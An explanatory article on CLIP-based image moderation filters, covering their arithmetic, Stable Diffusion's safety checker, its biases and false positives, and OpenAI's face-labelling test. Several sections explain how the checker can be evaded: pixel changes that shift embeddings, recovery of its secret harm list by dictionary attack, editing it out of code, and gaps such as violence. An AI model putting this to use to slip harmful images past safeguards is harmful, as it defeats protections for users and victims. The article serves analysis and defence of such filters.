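# Bias and evasion risks in image moderation by similarity to text descriptions

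## How a filter compares images with descriptions of harm

A similarity filter moderates images by comparing them with text descriptions of harm, without being trained on examples of pictures that break the rules. The operator writes a word or short phrase, called a harm description, for each kind of content to keep out, such as "nude" or "violence". A model turns the picture and each harm description into lists of numbers of the same length, and a formula measures how close the picture's list is to each description's list. The filter blocks the picture if it is too close to any of the descriptions.

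These filters usually use CLIP, a model OpenAI released in January 2021. An operator can add a rule by editing a line of text, without collecting and labeling thousands of disturbing photographs. But the filter's working definition of "violence" comes from web captions that were not written as moderation policy. The filter blocks some harmless pictures and passes some harmful ones. How often these errors happen, and whom they affect, depends a good deal on the arithmetic the filter uses to turn a picture into a decision.

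### Training on pairs of images and captions

CLIP consists of two neural networks, the encoders. One takes in pixels and the other takes in words, and each returns a list of numbers of the same fixed length, an embedding. In ViT-L/14, a version common in filters, the list has 768 numbers. No single number stands for anything as simple as "contains blood". The information lies in the direction of the whole list compared with other lists, and cosine similarity measures that:

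cos(v, t) = (v · t) / (|v| |t|)

The embedding of an image, v, and the embedding of a text, t, are lists of numbers that can be treated as arrows in space. The product v · t is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |v| and |t| are the lengths of the arrows. The similarity is v · t divided by |v||t|. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, if v is (3, 4) and t is (4, 3), then v · t is 24, each length is 5, and the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96.

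Before training, the embeddings are arbitrary. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They trained both encoders together on 400 million captioned images from the internet, in batches of 32,768 pairs. For each batch, the program computes the similarity of every image with every caption, giving a square grid of just over a billion numbers with the true pairs along the diagonal. Training adjusts the encoders so that these similarities can be used to pick out the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption.

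A single number, the loss, measures how badly the guesses went, and training adjusts both encoders a little at a time to bring it down. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, write the loss out in full. With N pairs in the batch, and sᵢⱼ as shorthand for cos(vᵢ, tⱼ)/τ, it comes to:

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ) ) ]

The first fraction is the share of its confidence that the model assigns to image i's own caption, out of all N captions. The second is the share it assigns to caption i's own image, out of all N images. If both shares were 1 for every pair, their logarithms would be 0 and so would the loss. If the model spread its confidence evenly over 32,768 candidates, the loss would be about 10.4. To raise the fractions, the encoders have to bring matching pairs together, which increases the numerators, and push mismatched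 pairs apart, which decreases the denominators. This is why the model is called contrastive.

The temperature τ is a small positive number learned during training. Dividing similarities by τ enlarges the differences between them. Radford and colleagues capped this scaling at a factor of 100, so the scores in OpenAI's *CLIP*, the repository from which developers download the model, are cosine similarities times 100.

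This loss has no term for harm, nudity or the fairness of a caption. Al Sahili and colleagues point out that the model learns from how images and captions are paired within a batch, not from demographic labels as such, and that the most common kinds of caption dominate. So if people on the web use a certain word more often with pictures of one group than with pictures of another, embeddings that reproduce this pattern will tend to have a lower loss than embeddings that do not.

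### Two decision rules

A similarity is only a number, and a filter needs a yes or a no. One rule is forced choice. The operator supplies a fixed list of labels, and the model must pick the best match among them. The softmax formula turns the similarities into percentages that add up to 100:

share of label k = exp(100 · cos(v, tₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(100 · cos(v, tⱼ))

Radford and colleagues tested CLIP this way on ordinary recognition tasks, putting each label into a sentence such as "A photo of a dog". On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, CLIP matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, an established network, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples used to train ResNet-50. Classifying images by text descriptions alone, with no labelled examples of the task, is called "zero-shot" classification.

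Suppose a photograph of a rugby tackle has a similarity of 0.25 to "violence" and 0.23 to "sport". The filter multiplies these by 100 to get scores of 25 and 23. The gap of 2 gives odds of e², or about 7.4 to 1, so "violence" gets 88% and "sport" 12%. The image is at nearly the same angle to both words, about 75.5 degrees from "violence" and 76.7 degrees from "sport", even though 88% looks like a confident answer.

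The example is typical. A sample in OpenAI's repository gives CLIP a picture of a diagram and three labels, and the output is 99.3% for "a diagram", 0.4% for "a dog" and 0.3% for "a cat". These percentages come from a softmax, and reversing it gives a gap in similarity of only about 0.055 between the first two labels. Image-text similarities generally fall within a narrow range. In *AI-powered anti-CSAM filter for Stable Diffusion* (CSAM is child sexual abuse material), the developer dbzer0 reports that most words in a working filter score between 0.13 and 0.22.

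A small shift in an embedding can therefore change which description matches best. Any change to the pixels moves the embedding somewhat, though the picture may look much the same to a person. If a change to the rugby photograph lowers its similarity to "violence" by 0.03 and leaves its similarity to "sport" unchanged, the scores become 22 for "violence" and 23 for "sport", and "sport" now ranks first with 73%.

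The other rule gives each harm description a threshold of its own and blocks the image if it passes any of them:

block if cos(v, tₖ) > θₖ for at least one k

Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download, came with a filter of this type that used 17 harm descriptions, as Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out from its code in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*. The filter scores each description separately, without a softmax, so the labels don't compete. The narrow band of similarities makes this rule sensitive too. With a threshold of 0.24, the filter blocks the rugby photograph at a similarity of 0.25 and passes it at 0.23.

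The two rules fail differently. Forced choice always returns a label from its list, so a picture of a teapot offered only "violence" and "nudity" must be labelled one or the other. The score for each label also depends on the other labels. In the rugby example, adding a third label, "film still", with a similarity of 0.26 lowers the score for "violence" from 88% to 26%, although the similarity between "violence" and the image has not changed. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) reports this effect on real faces, where adding the label "child" sharply reduced the number of young people whom the model matched with offensive labels. Under the threshold rule, a new description can only add to what the filter blocks, so a rugby photograph too similar to "violence" is blocked however closely it also matches "sport".

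Results from one rule therefore do not directly apply to the other. A forced-choice test can show that CLIP puts a group's faces nearer to "criminal" than to the other labels, but not whether the similarity is high enough to trigger a filter with a threshold, because the test's percentages reflect only differences between labels.

### Similarity filters and embedding classifiers

Many filters use CLIP without any descriptions of harm. Their developers run images that people have labelled as harmful or harmless through CLIP's image encoder, then train a small network on the embeddings. The network takes the embedding of a new image and returns a score. This design, called an embedding classifier, doesn't use CLIP's text encoder, although developers may describe both it and filters that compare images with text as "CLIP-based".

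In their simplest forms, a linear embedding classifier and a similarity filter use nearly the same mathematics. The classifier multiplies each entry of the image embedding v by a weight, adds up the results and blocks the image if the sum passes a cut-off. Once both embeddings have length 1, the filter does the same with the entries of the text embedding t as the weights. These weights come from the text encoder's processing of a phrase, rather than from labelled examples. Radford and colleagues describe zero-shot classification in these terms. On most of their test datasets, zero-shot CLIP fell 10% to 25% short of a linear classifier trained with labels on the same embeddings. Those were general recognition tasks, so the figure is at best a rough guide to moderation.

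The distinction between similarity filters and embedding classifiers matters when judging evidence about filters, because some faults affect only one design and others affect both. A strange association between a phrase and a group of people affects a similarity filter that uses the phrase. An embedding classifier may not share it, though it may have learned other strange associations from the people who labelled its examples. Faults in the image encoder can affect both designs. If the encoder gives two pictures almost the same embedding, neither design can reliably tell them apart. Altering an image so that its embedding moves also changes the input to both, although a change that gets past one may not get past the other.

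Some filters compare by similarity but also rely on training. Q16, which Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting published in 2022, compares an image with two vectors, one for risky content and one for harmless content, and makes a forced choice of the closer one by cosine similarity. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark for image generators, says that both vectors were learned in training, so Q16 is not a zero-shot filter. The benchmark also uses a plain embedding classifier on CLIP's image features.

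### Where the filters sit

One place to use such a filter is on the output of an image generator, before the user sees the picture. AI Horde, a free service that generates images on contributors' machines, uses CLIP to check every picture against a list of words. Its creator, dbzer0, built the check to stop sexual imagery of children. Some of the words describe signs of childhood and others describe sexual content. The service allows either on its own, so the filter censors a picture only when it finds both. Operators can install the check as a software library, AI Horde's *horde-safety*.

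Filters also clean training data by discarding images before a new model learns from them. NVIDIA's *NSFW Filter*, part of the company's software for preparing datasets, uses an embedding classifier on ViT-L/14 embeddings. (NSFW, "not safe for work", is a loose label used mostly for sexual images.) By default, the filter removes every image that scores above 0.5. The score is the small network's estimate of a probability, not a cosine similarity. A cosine similarity of 0.5 would lie far outside the band that dbzer0 reports. NVIDIA advises users to look at a sample of scores before choosing a threshold.

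Platforms also run such filters on what their users upload. *Zero-Shot Content Moderation with OpenAI's New CLIP Model* describes an early case. Roboflow, a computer vision company, hid pictures that players submitted to an online game if their similarity to the text "NSFW" passed a threshold. It later added phrases such as "racist symbols". *fedi safety*, a tool for people who run servers on the discussion network Lemmy, scans stored images with CLIP and by default deletes suspected abuse material.

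Larger platforms can afford to have people review a filter's matches. Discord's *How We Leverage Machine Learning to Fight Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2023) describes an open-source image model that looks for abuse images not yet in any database, with staff who review each match before Discord reports it. Discord does not name the model, so this is an example of human review but not necessarily of CLIP. With this review, a wrong match takes up some of a reviewer's time, whereas a filter that acts without review would delete the user's picture.

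### Counting the errors

A false positive is a harmless image that the filter flags, and a false negative is a harmful image that it passes. "Harmful" here means whatever the policy in force forbids. On AI Horde an adult nude is permitted content, so flagging one is a false positive; on a platform that bans nudity it would be a correct hit. Each error has a rate with its own denominator:

false positive rate = harmless images flagged / all harmless images

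false negative rate = harmful images passed / all harmful images

Lowering the similarity threshold catches more harmful images but also flags more harmless ones. A single error rate is not enough to judge a filter, since one that blocks every image has no false negatives.

The share of flagged images that are harmless can be far higher than the false positive rate, and the two are easy to confuse. If 1,000 of a million uploads are harmful, a filter with a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 10% catches 900 harmful images and flags 9,990 harmless ones, so about 92% of the images it flags are harmless. According to the documentation of *fedi safety*, the tool flags under 1% of images on average, many of them wrongly. The documentation tells administrators to worry if they see no false positives.

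A low overall false positive rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. If a filter flags 90 of 9,000 harmless pictures of people in group A and 100 of 1,000 in group B, the overall rate is 1.9%, but the rate is 1% for group A and 10% for group B. In the face test by Agarwal and colleagues, CLIP assigned non-human labels to 4.9% of all images but to 14.4% of the images of Black people.

A filter's errors are easiest to miss when they affect a small group of pictures. When dbzer0's filter compared pictures with the word "infant", pictures of pregnant women scored very high, and the filter consistently censored nude ones that the rules allowed. These errors would barely have changed an average over all the pictures on the service. The fix was to score each picture for "pregnant" as well and, if that score was very high, require a higher "infant" score before censoring it.

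A fair comparison between groups uses only harmless pictures of each, because if one group's pictures break the rules more often, even a perfect filter will flag more of them. The ratio between two groups' rates also doesn't show how common the errors are. Al Sahili and colleagues therefore report the overall frequency of harmful labels alongside the disparity. In their example, a model labels 12% of portraits of Black men and 8% of portraits of white men "criminal", a relative gap of 50%. Rates of 0.12% and 0.08% would produce the same gap with a hundredth of the wrong labels.

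## Stable Diffusion's safety checker

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public on August 22, 2022. Developers had added its safety checker, the filter with 17 harm descriptions, to the code only three days earlier. The checker replaces each picture it blocks with a black one. It came without documentation, and its developers published only the embeddings of the descriptions, so Rando and colleagues had to recover the words.

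### The steps from picture to decision

The released code, Hugging Face's *safety checker* (2023), belongs to Diffusers, a library for running image generators that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, maintains. The code takes a generated picture through these steps:

1. It normalizes the pixel values so that they resemble those of CLIP's training images.
2. CLIP ViT-L/14 turns the picture into an embedding, v.
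3. The program computes the cosine similarity of v with three "special care" descriptions, all of them phrases for children. If any similarity is above that description's threshold, the program sets an adjustment, a, to 0.01. Otherwise a stays at 0.
4. The program computes the similarity of v with each of the 17 harm descriptions, t₁ to t₁₇, and works out a score for each from its threshold θₖ:

score for description k = cos(v, tₖ) − θₖ + a

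5. If at least one score is above 0, the user gets a black picture.

These steps don't use CLIP's text encoder because the developers had already run it once on each phrase and stored the results. This let them distribute a working filter without the text of the phrases.

| Threshold | Harm descriptions |
|---|---|
| 0.18 | sexual |
| 0.19 | dick, explicit content, fuck, naked, nsfw, nude, porn, uncensored, vagina |
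| 0.20 | areola |
| 0.21 | 18+, naked breast, nipples, sex, visible nipples |
| 0.22 | naked child |

The special care descriptions and their thresholds are "little girl" (0.19), "young girl" (0.20) and "young child" (0.22). A higher threshold is not necessarily more lenient, because ordinary pictures may score higher against some phrases than against others.

The developers set these thresholds by hand, according to natolambert's *Add safety module functionality to readme*, a short text added to the model's documentation after its release. It also describes the checker as comparing "class probabilities", which is misleading because the code produces no probabilities.

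### The stricter rule for pictures of children

Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.185 to "nude", whose threshold is 0.19, and falls well short of the other 16 thresholds. Its score for "nude" is 0.185 − 0.19, or −0.005, so the checker lets it through. A second picture has the same similarity to "nude" but also a similarity of 0.21 to "young girl", which is above that description's threshold of 0.20. This sets *a* to 0.01, which raises the score for "nude" to 0.005, and the checker blocks the picture. Adding 0.01 to every score is the same as lowering every threshold by 0.01, so the thresholds for the second picture are effectively 0.17 to 0.21.

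Rando and colleagues describe the rule this way in their main text, but the pseudocode in their appendix appears to reverse it. There, the adjustment is 0 if a picture matches a special care description and 0.01 if it doesn't. Read literally, the pseudocode would block the first picture and pass the second. The released code does the opposite. So does Bumblebee, a library whose developers rewrote the checker in the programming language Elixir and noted in a comment that the rule lowers the threshold.

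A special care match never blocks a picture by itself, so a photograph of a child in a winter coat may match all three descriptions and still pass. The rule changes the outcome only for pictures that would otherwise have missed a threshold by less than 0.01. For "nude", it moves the boundary from an angle of 79.0 degrees to 79.6. Stable Diffusion's checker is meant to block nudity at any age, unlike AI Horde's, which allows adult nudity.

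Under the stricter rule, a harmless picture of a child on a beach can be wrongly flagged at a lower similarity score than a harmless picture of an adult there. Two of the three special care descriptions mention girls and none mentions boys, so the rule may affect harmless pictures of girls more often. The list alone isn't enough to tell whether it does, but a later audit measured the checker's error rates by gender, skin tone and age.

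The special care rule normally makes the filter stricter for pictures that resemble children, but it would make the filter more lenient for them if an operator raised the starting adjustment above 0.01. The default starting value is 0, and Hugging Face notes in a code comment that a higher value makes the filter stronger but blocks more harmless pictures. However, a special care match sets the adjustment to 0.01 instead of adding 0.01 to it. With a starting value of 0.02, the filter would lower its thresholds by 0.01 for pictures that resemble children and by 0.02 for all others.

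### What the list leaves out

All 17 descriptions concern nudity or sex, so the checker did not block the violent and gory pictures, including some of children, that Rando and colleagues generated. Better embeddings would not have helped, because a picture of a killing doesn't match "nude" or any of the other descriptions.

Stable Diffusion's terms of use prohibited more than its safety checker screened for. *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* (Boykis, 2022) quotes the model's documentation, which counts "representations of egregious violence and gore" as misuse, along with demeaning portrayals of people and impersonation without consent. A service that relied on the checker to enforce those terms would have enforced only the ones about sexual content. Boykis, who had worked on content moderation, expected the checker's list of 17 concepts to become very long, as such lists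 usually do.

The checker can also miss content that is on its list. One embedding represents everything in the picture, so explicit content in only part of it may not bring the embedding close enough to a harm description. Rando and colleagues suggest checking parts of the picture separately, or training CLIP further so that explicit content has more influence on the embedding. Checking parts separately would probably also raise the number of false positives, since each picture would have several chances to exceed a threshold by accident.

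### Harmless pictures that the checker blocked

The clearest false positives involve Donald Trump. Rando and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of him jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and ran the request 15 times with different random seeds so that each picture would be different. The checker blocked 8 of the 15. When they replaced his name with "Joe Biden", "Penelope Cruz", "a man" or "a woman", it blocked none. The blocked pictures they published are not explicit, but all of these exceeded the threshold for "nsfw", and some also exceeded those for "uncensored" and "18+".

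Unlike the others on the list, those three descriptions don't name anything visible. People attach them as tags to web content for many reasons, so CLIP's embeddings of them reflect whatever the tagged pictures had in common. If web captions often paired Trump's name or face with such tags, that would explain the result, but the researchers did not trace the result to the training data.

The sample is small, with only 15 pictures from one prompt. With 8 blocked, a 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 27% to 79%, and it applies only to this prompt. The paper doesn't give the number of pictures made for each of the other names. Still, only the name changed between prompts, so the swimsuit or the pool is unlikely to explain the difference. The result is consistent with the researchers' explanation that CLIP places pictures of Trump close to "nsfw".

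Some abstract images were also too close to the harm descriptions. Rando and colleagues show two that the Twitter user Hannu Töyrylä had shared. Both matched "nude", and one also matched "vagina". Both also matched a special care description, so the checker applied its stricter rule for children to them.

Boykis got a black picture when trying to generate dolphins for a blog post. The accompanying message said that the checker had detected potential NSFW content and suggested another prompt or seed, but didn't identify the description the picture had matched. The checker computes a score for every description but returns only a yes or no, so users who suspect a mistake can't tell what caused it. To address this, Rando and colleagues published a tool that shows which descriptions an image matches.

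When the safety checker returns a black picture for a harmless request, the fault is sometimes in the generator. CVPR Daily, the newsletter of a computer vision conference, reported in an interview with two researchers that the prompt "Asian woman" could lead to a blocked image. Their paper, *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023), points to the generator's training data as a cause. For each of 50 countries, the team searched a large part of that data for the 100 images closest to the country's name followed by "body". For Japan, over 90% of these images were explicit, against an average of 22% across the countries. Stable Diffusion reproduced the pattern, often adding nudity that the user had not asked for, which the checker is right to block.

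The anecdotes do not establish the checker's error rate. *Safe Latent Diffusion* did not use the checker to count inappropriate images in its experiments because of a "high false positive rate", but gave no figure. The paper does describe the checker as suitable for warning users and hiding possibly inappropriate images. False positives matter less there, because a needless warning delays a user by only a few seconds, whereas in an experiment they distort the results. UnsafeBench, a later benchmark, measured the checker's accuracy on a large set of labelled images.

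### The dispute over the hidden list

The developers told Rando and colleagues that they hid the descriptions to limit users' exposure to explicit terms. natolambert gave a second reason in the documentation, which was to make reverse-engineering less likely.

Rando and colleagues soon recovered the secret list by guessing. CLIP's text encoder always gives the same phrase the same embedding, so they could check each guess against the stored embeddings. They ran a dictionary of common English words, profanities, body parts and names of Reddit forums through the encoder. A similarity of 1 to a stored embedding meant that they had found the phrase behind it. Because related words have similar embeddings, high scores for individual words also led them to two-word phrases such as "explicit content".

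The researchers recovered 15 of the 17 harm descriptions and two of the three special care descriptions exactly. The computation took about a minute on a graphics card that anyone could rent for less than a dollar. Their guesses for the other three phrases were close, with similarities of 0.93 to 0.95. After they released the paper, someone pointed them to the plain-text list in an online repository belonging to LAION, the group behind Stable Diffusion's training data. No other page linked to the list. It confirmed their results and supplied the missing phrases, such as "naked child", which they had guessed was "naked person". It also had five special care descriptions, while the checker uses three, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

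Rando and colleagues accept that sparing users explicit terms is a valid aim, but they argue that the harm from secrecy outweighs it. Their main argument rests on the long-standing principle in computer security that a system should stay secure even if outsiders know how it works. Openness lets others find faults and fix them. Developers who built applications on Stable Diffusion had no way to know that the checker ignored violence, so they had no reason to add a second filter for it. A hidden list could also conceal censorship, because nobody outside can check what it blocks. The researchers call for a public record of each filter's known failures, like those kept for software vulnerabilities, and a contact to whom people can report new ones.

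The developers could have answered much of this criticism without publishing any explicit words. In the discussion under natolambert's text, a user asked for at least broad hints about what the checker detected "besides nudity". The user explained that some people want to be sure that certain things won't appear, and others want to know if the filter hides too much. A contributor passed the question on to two colleagues, and the thread ends there. A one-line reply that the checker covers only sexual content would have told application developers most of what they needed.

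Secrecy was also weak protection against people who wanted to avoid the checker, because anyone who runs Stable Diffusion on their own computer can remove it. In *Weird behavior with StableDiffusionSafetyChecker*, a thread on a forum for people learning machine learning, a user disabled the checker by editing a few lines of code after it was triggered by a picture of a toy with a plane. Hiding the list makes more sense on a hosted service, where users can't change the filter. But the stored embeddings were public, so even there secrecy added little more than a minute's work for someone trying to evade the checker. It most hindered people who intended to keep the checker on and needed to know what it would miss.

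### What current generators use

The checker is still available with the original model. Hugging Face's *Text-to-image*, the documentation for version 0.38 of Diffusers, lists it as a component of the Stable Diffusion pipeline. Later models from Stability AI do not include it by default. Two threads on Hugging Face's forum, *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?* and *SDXL Safety Checker*, explain how to add it by hand to Stable Diffusion 2.1 and its successor SDXL. This works because the checker needs only the finished picture, regardless of which model made it.

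One adaptation, littletry's *nsfw-filter-custom*, is available on Replicate, a service that runs AI models for its customers. It lets operators relax the ordinary thresholds but not the special care rule. According to Replicate's *Safety checking*, the service turns on a safety checker for SDXL and for Flux, a newer family of generators, when people use them through its website. Replicate says this protection covers violence as well as nudity, and warns that it can be too restrictive.

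For Stable Diffusion 2, the developers removed sexual material from the training data, which Rando and colleagues had said would probably be much more effective than any filter on the output. *Safe Latent Diffusion* compares versions 1.4 and 2 on prompts written by real users, using automatic classifiers to judge the pictures. On prompts in the sexual category, the share of inappropriate pictures fell from 35% with version 1.4 to 29% with version 2. On the prompts that paired a country's name with "body", it fell from 36% to 12%. Across all seven categories of harm, which include violence and hate, it barely changed, from 39% to 40%. The classifiers also flagged some unobjectionable pictures, so the true shares are probably lower. The overall result is still what one would expect from a measure aimed only at sexual content, which, like the checker's list, doesn't cover other harms such as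 violence.

Flux comes from Black Forest Labs, whose founders include creators of Stable Diffusion. According to its *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), the company filters nude and pornographic images out of the training data, trains the finished model further to suppress certain concepts, and supplies separate filters for people who run the model themselves. On its hosted services, the filters also cover hate, violence and gore, and depictions of self-harm.

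Those filters do not have to work by similarity to a phrase. The sample code for FLUX.1 Kontext, an image-editing model, in *Correct safety filter* loads a filter named after Pixtral, a model that can answer questions about images. For the FLUX.2 family, the filters check both user inputs and the model's outputs, and look for protected material such as copyrighted characters as well as sexual content. Diffusers added a newer model, FLUX.3 Image Klein, in October 2026, according to Releasebot's *diffusers Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

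Whether a filter runs depends on the model's licence and on who operates it. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 klein base 4B* says that operators of the 9-billion-parameter version must use filters or manual review, but only encourages them for the 4-billion-parameter version, which has a more permissive licence. The same requirement applies to the larger FLUX.2 [dev]. Unsloth's *FLUX.2 dev*, which republishes that model and its documentation, adds that Black Forest Labs may contact known operators at random to check that they comply. NVIDIA's *FLUX.2-klein-4B* leaves content filtering to users and directs them to NVIDIA's own guardrails, which work before and after generation.

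The published evidence for this layered approach mostly concerns harmful pictures that get through. Black Forest Labs hired an outside firm, Cinder, to attack its models and those of competitors with about 3,800 prompts aimed at producing sexual images of children or of real people without their consent, and human reviewers judged the results. The company reports that its FLUX.2 models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open models, and that the extra training had removed 77% to 98% of those found in earlier versions. The test did not measure how well these protections hold up when someone retrains the model. The company also gives no false positive rate, so readers can't tell whether an operator who replaces the 2022 checker with the newer filters would wrongly block fewer pictures of swimsuits and dolphins.

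## OpenAI's 2021 test of CLIP on faces

The blocked pictures of Donald Trump came from one prompt, but OpenAI had already tested how CLIP labels thousands of ordinary faces. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reported the results, and Agarwal and colleagues published them again in August 2021 in a paper about CLIP's wider effects. Later work on bias in CLIP often cites the test, though OpenAI was not testing a filter.

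### The portraits and the 21 labels

The researchers took 10,000 portraits from FairFace, a collection of cropped face photographs from Flickr with roughly equal numbers from seven racial groups. They used CLIP ViT-L/14, the version in Stable Diffusion's safety checker, and made it choose the best match for each portrait from 21 labels:

- 14 labels for people, one for the men and one for the women of each racial group
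- four non-human labels: "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan"
- three crime labels: "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"

The researchers counted every non-human label as an error because all the images were portraits of people. Crime labels are harder to check, but they counted those as errors too because a cropped face contains no evidence of a theft.

FairFace's racial groups are approximate. As Wolfe and Caliskan point out in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI* (2022), crowd workers assigned them by looking at the photographs, so the groups reflect how other people saw a face, not how the person identifies. The seven categories also leave out some large populations.

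### Two harms that fall on different groups

CLIP gave a non-human label to 4.9% of all the portraits. The rates by group, in percent, were:

| FairFace group | Non-human label | Crime label | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4 | 16.4 | 30.8 |
| Indian | 7.6 | 24.4 | 32.0 |
| White | 5.5 | 24.9 | 30.4 |
| Latino | 3.7 | 10.8 | 14.5 |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0 | 19.7 | 21.7 |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9 | 4.4 | 6.3 |
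| East Asian | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Black faces got non-human labels far more often than faces from any other group. The confidence interval for their rate is 12.6% to 16.4%, above the 7.6% rate for Indian faces. White and Indian faces got crime labels most often, but the difference between their rates is too small to be meaningful with about 1,400 portraits per group. Men got crime labels more often than women (16.5% versus 9.8%).

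The last column is the sum of the other two, since each portrait got only one label. This combined rate is about the same for Black, Indian and White faces. Reporting it alone would hide that Black faces were 2.6 times as likely as White faces to get a non-human label, while White faces were 1.5 times as likely as Black faces to get a crime label. A non-human label is also the more offensive error for a Black face, because comparing Black people to apes is an old racist insult.

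Short summaries of the test often omit this pattern. Al Sahili and colleagues write that CLIP misclassified Black faces as "gorilla" or "thief", which is true but leaves out that crime labels went to White faces more often. Biometric Update's *Bias found in new OpenAI computer vision model* gives the crime results by sex and age but not by race. It also mistakes the 14% rate for Black people's share of all non-human labels. With seven groups of equal size, a 14% share would mean no disparity. The actual share, calculated from the published rates, is about 41%.

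### Possible reasons for the crime labels

CLIP presumably picked up links between groups and crime from its training data. OpenAI has not released that data, but *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) looked for such links in a public collection of 400 million captioned web images. Men, and people who appeared Middle Eastern or Black, were more strongly correlated than expected with crime-related content or negative sentiment. If CLIP's data is similar, that could help explain the rates for men and for Middle Eastern faces, but not why White faces had a higher rate than Black ones.

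Forcing CLIP to choose one label may explain part of this result. CLIP picks a crime label when it matches the face better than the other labels do, which can happen because the correct label matches badly. Wolfe and Caliskan offered a smaller version of CLIP the label "a photo of a person" alongside labels that named a race. The label without a race ranked first for 47.9% of White faces and for less than 17% of any other group. Similarly, when OpenAI tested CLIP on FairFace portraits, it identified race correctly for 58.3% of White faces and 91.3% of all others. A label for White men or women therefore tends to match White faces weakly, so "criminal" can score higher even if the face is not especially close to it.

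The same reasoning would help explain the gap between the sexes. In Wolfe and Caliskan's test, the plain label beat the gender labels for 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women. But neither team tested the explanation on crime labels, and it fails for Indian faces. The plain label beat the race labels for under 1.5% of Indian faces, so the race labels should have been strong alternatives to the crime labels, yet almost a quarter of Indian faces got a crime label.

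Differences in expression and lighting between the photographs could also have affected the labels. In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) used 18,000 synthetic faces that varied in one feature at a time, and measured their similarity to words for personality traits. Smiling changed the similarities more than age did, and lighting about as much as age. FairFace is balanced by race but not by expression or lighting. If people in one group smiled less in their photographs, that might explain some of the group's crime labels.

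### Adding the label "child"

Young people fared worst in the original test. About 18% of those under 20 got a crime label and 14% a non-human one. Agarwal and colleagues then ran the test again with one more label, "child". This table gives the percentage of portraits in each age group that got a label of either harmful kind:

| Age | Original 21 labels | With "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 30.3 | 2.3 |
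| 3–9 | 35.0 | 4.3 |
| 10–19 | 29.5 | 14.7 |
| 20–29 | 16.3 | 15.0 |
| 30–39 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| 40–49 | 18.5 | 18.2 |
| 50–59 | 19.1 | 18.6 |
| 60–69 | 16.2 | 15.5 |
| Over 70 | 10.4 | 9.4 |

Adding the label "child" could only lower the rates of harmful labels or leave them unchanged, so the main finding is the size of the drop. In a forced choice, a new harmless label can only take portraits away from the harmful labels, never add to them. The new label removed about 90% of the harmful labels for children under 10 and half of those for ages 10 to 19, whose rate ended up level with that of people in their twenties. The rate for people over 70 fell by one percentage point, which means that "child" was the best match for about 1% of them, so the new label also introduced a few errors.

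Wolfe and Caliskan's results suggest that the word worked so well because children's faces closely match words about age, which OpenAI's original list lacked. Among children aged 3 to 9, "a photo of a person" matched better than both gender labels for 59% of boys and 38% of girls, so words for men and women often suit a child's face poorly. When the other labels gave age ranges instead, "a photo of a person" was the best match for less than 1% of children under 10.

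The list of labels was therefore a cause of the errors. When the label "child" was added, CLIP assigned it to many of the children it had previously matched with "thief" or "animal", although the model and the photographs had not changed. The new label barely helped adults, and 13% to 19% of those aged 20 to 69 still got a harmful label. The researchers report no run with a neutral label, such as "person", that might have helped adults in the same way.

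The results also depend on which harmful words are used as labels. In *Uncovering Bias in Foundation Models* (2025), "fraudster" was matched to between 35% and 83% of FairFace portraits, depending on the group, while "criminal" was matched to between 2% and 29%. This difference would be hard to predict from the words alone, since a face can't show either. Al Sahili and colleagues used the same version of CLIP as OpenAI but a different set of labels, and it assigned crime labels to 13% of FairFace portraits and non-human labels to 0%.

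The sentence around a label may affect the result. *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (2022) criticizes the original test as "lacking in details", because it is unclear whether OpenAI used bare words or put them into a sentence. A rerun with "a photo of a" before each label, on a smaller version of CLIP, gave crime labels to 26.9% of White faces, 3.0% of Black faces and 2.7% of Indian faces. Non-human labels almost disappeared. The rerun changed the model and perhaps the wording, so it can't separate their effects, but it suggests that the high rate for White faces depends less on these changes than the other results do.

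### From a forced choice to a threshold

OpenAI's test required CLIP to choose a label for every portrait, whereas a filter with a threshold may find no match. A large gap between groups in the forced choice can disappear under a threshold. Suppose two portraits both have a similarity of 0.20 to "criminal", but the first has a similarity of 0.19 to the correct label for its race and sex, and the second has 0.24. If CLIP must choose between the two labels, it labels the first person "criminal" but not the second. A filter that blocks anything above 0.22 for "criminal" passes both portraits, and one with a threshold of 0.19 blocks both.

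The gap could even reverse. Hausladen and colleagues found that some groups' faces have higher similarities to text in general, including a neutral phrase such as "a photo of a person". On FairFace, the average similarity to words for positive traits, such as "friendly", was 0.234 for Asian faces, 0.231 for White faces and 0.226 for Black faces. If a face's similarity to every label rises by the same amount, c, that amount cancels out of the softmax formula:

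exp(100 · (sₖ + c)) / Σⱼ exp(100 · (sⱼ + c)) = exp(100 · sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(100 · sⱼ)

Here sₖ is the similarity to label k. Under a threshold, c does not cancel, so sₖ + c may exceed θₖ even when sₖ does not. The 0.008 difference between Asian and Black faces is almost as large as the 0.01 by which Stable Diffusion's checker lowers its thresholds for pictures that resemble children. A similarity filter might therefore flag harmless pictures of Asian people more often than those of Black people, although East Asian faces got the fewest harmful labels in OpenAI's test. This is uncertain because the measurements used words for positive traits, not descriptions of harm. But Hausladen and colleagues also found that CLIP embeds opposite traits close together, so negative words may well show a similar difference.

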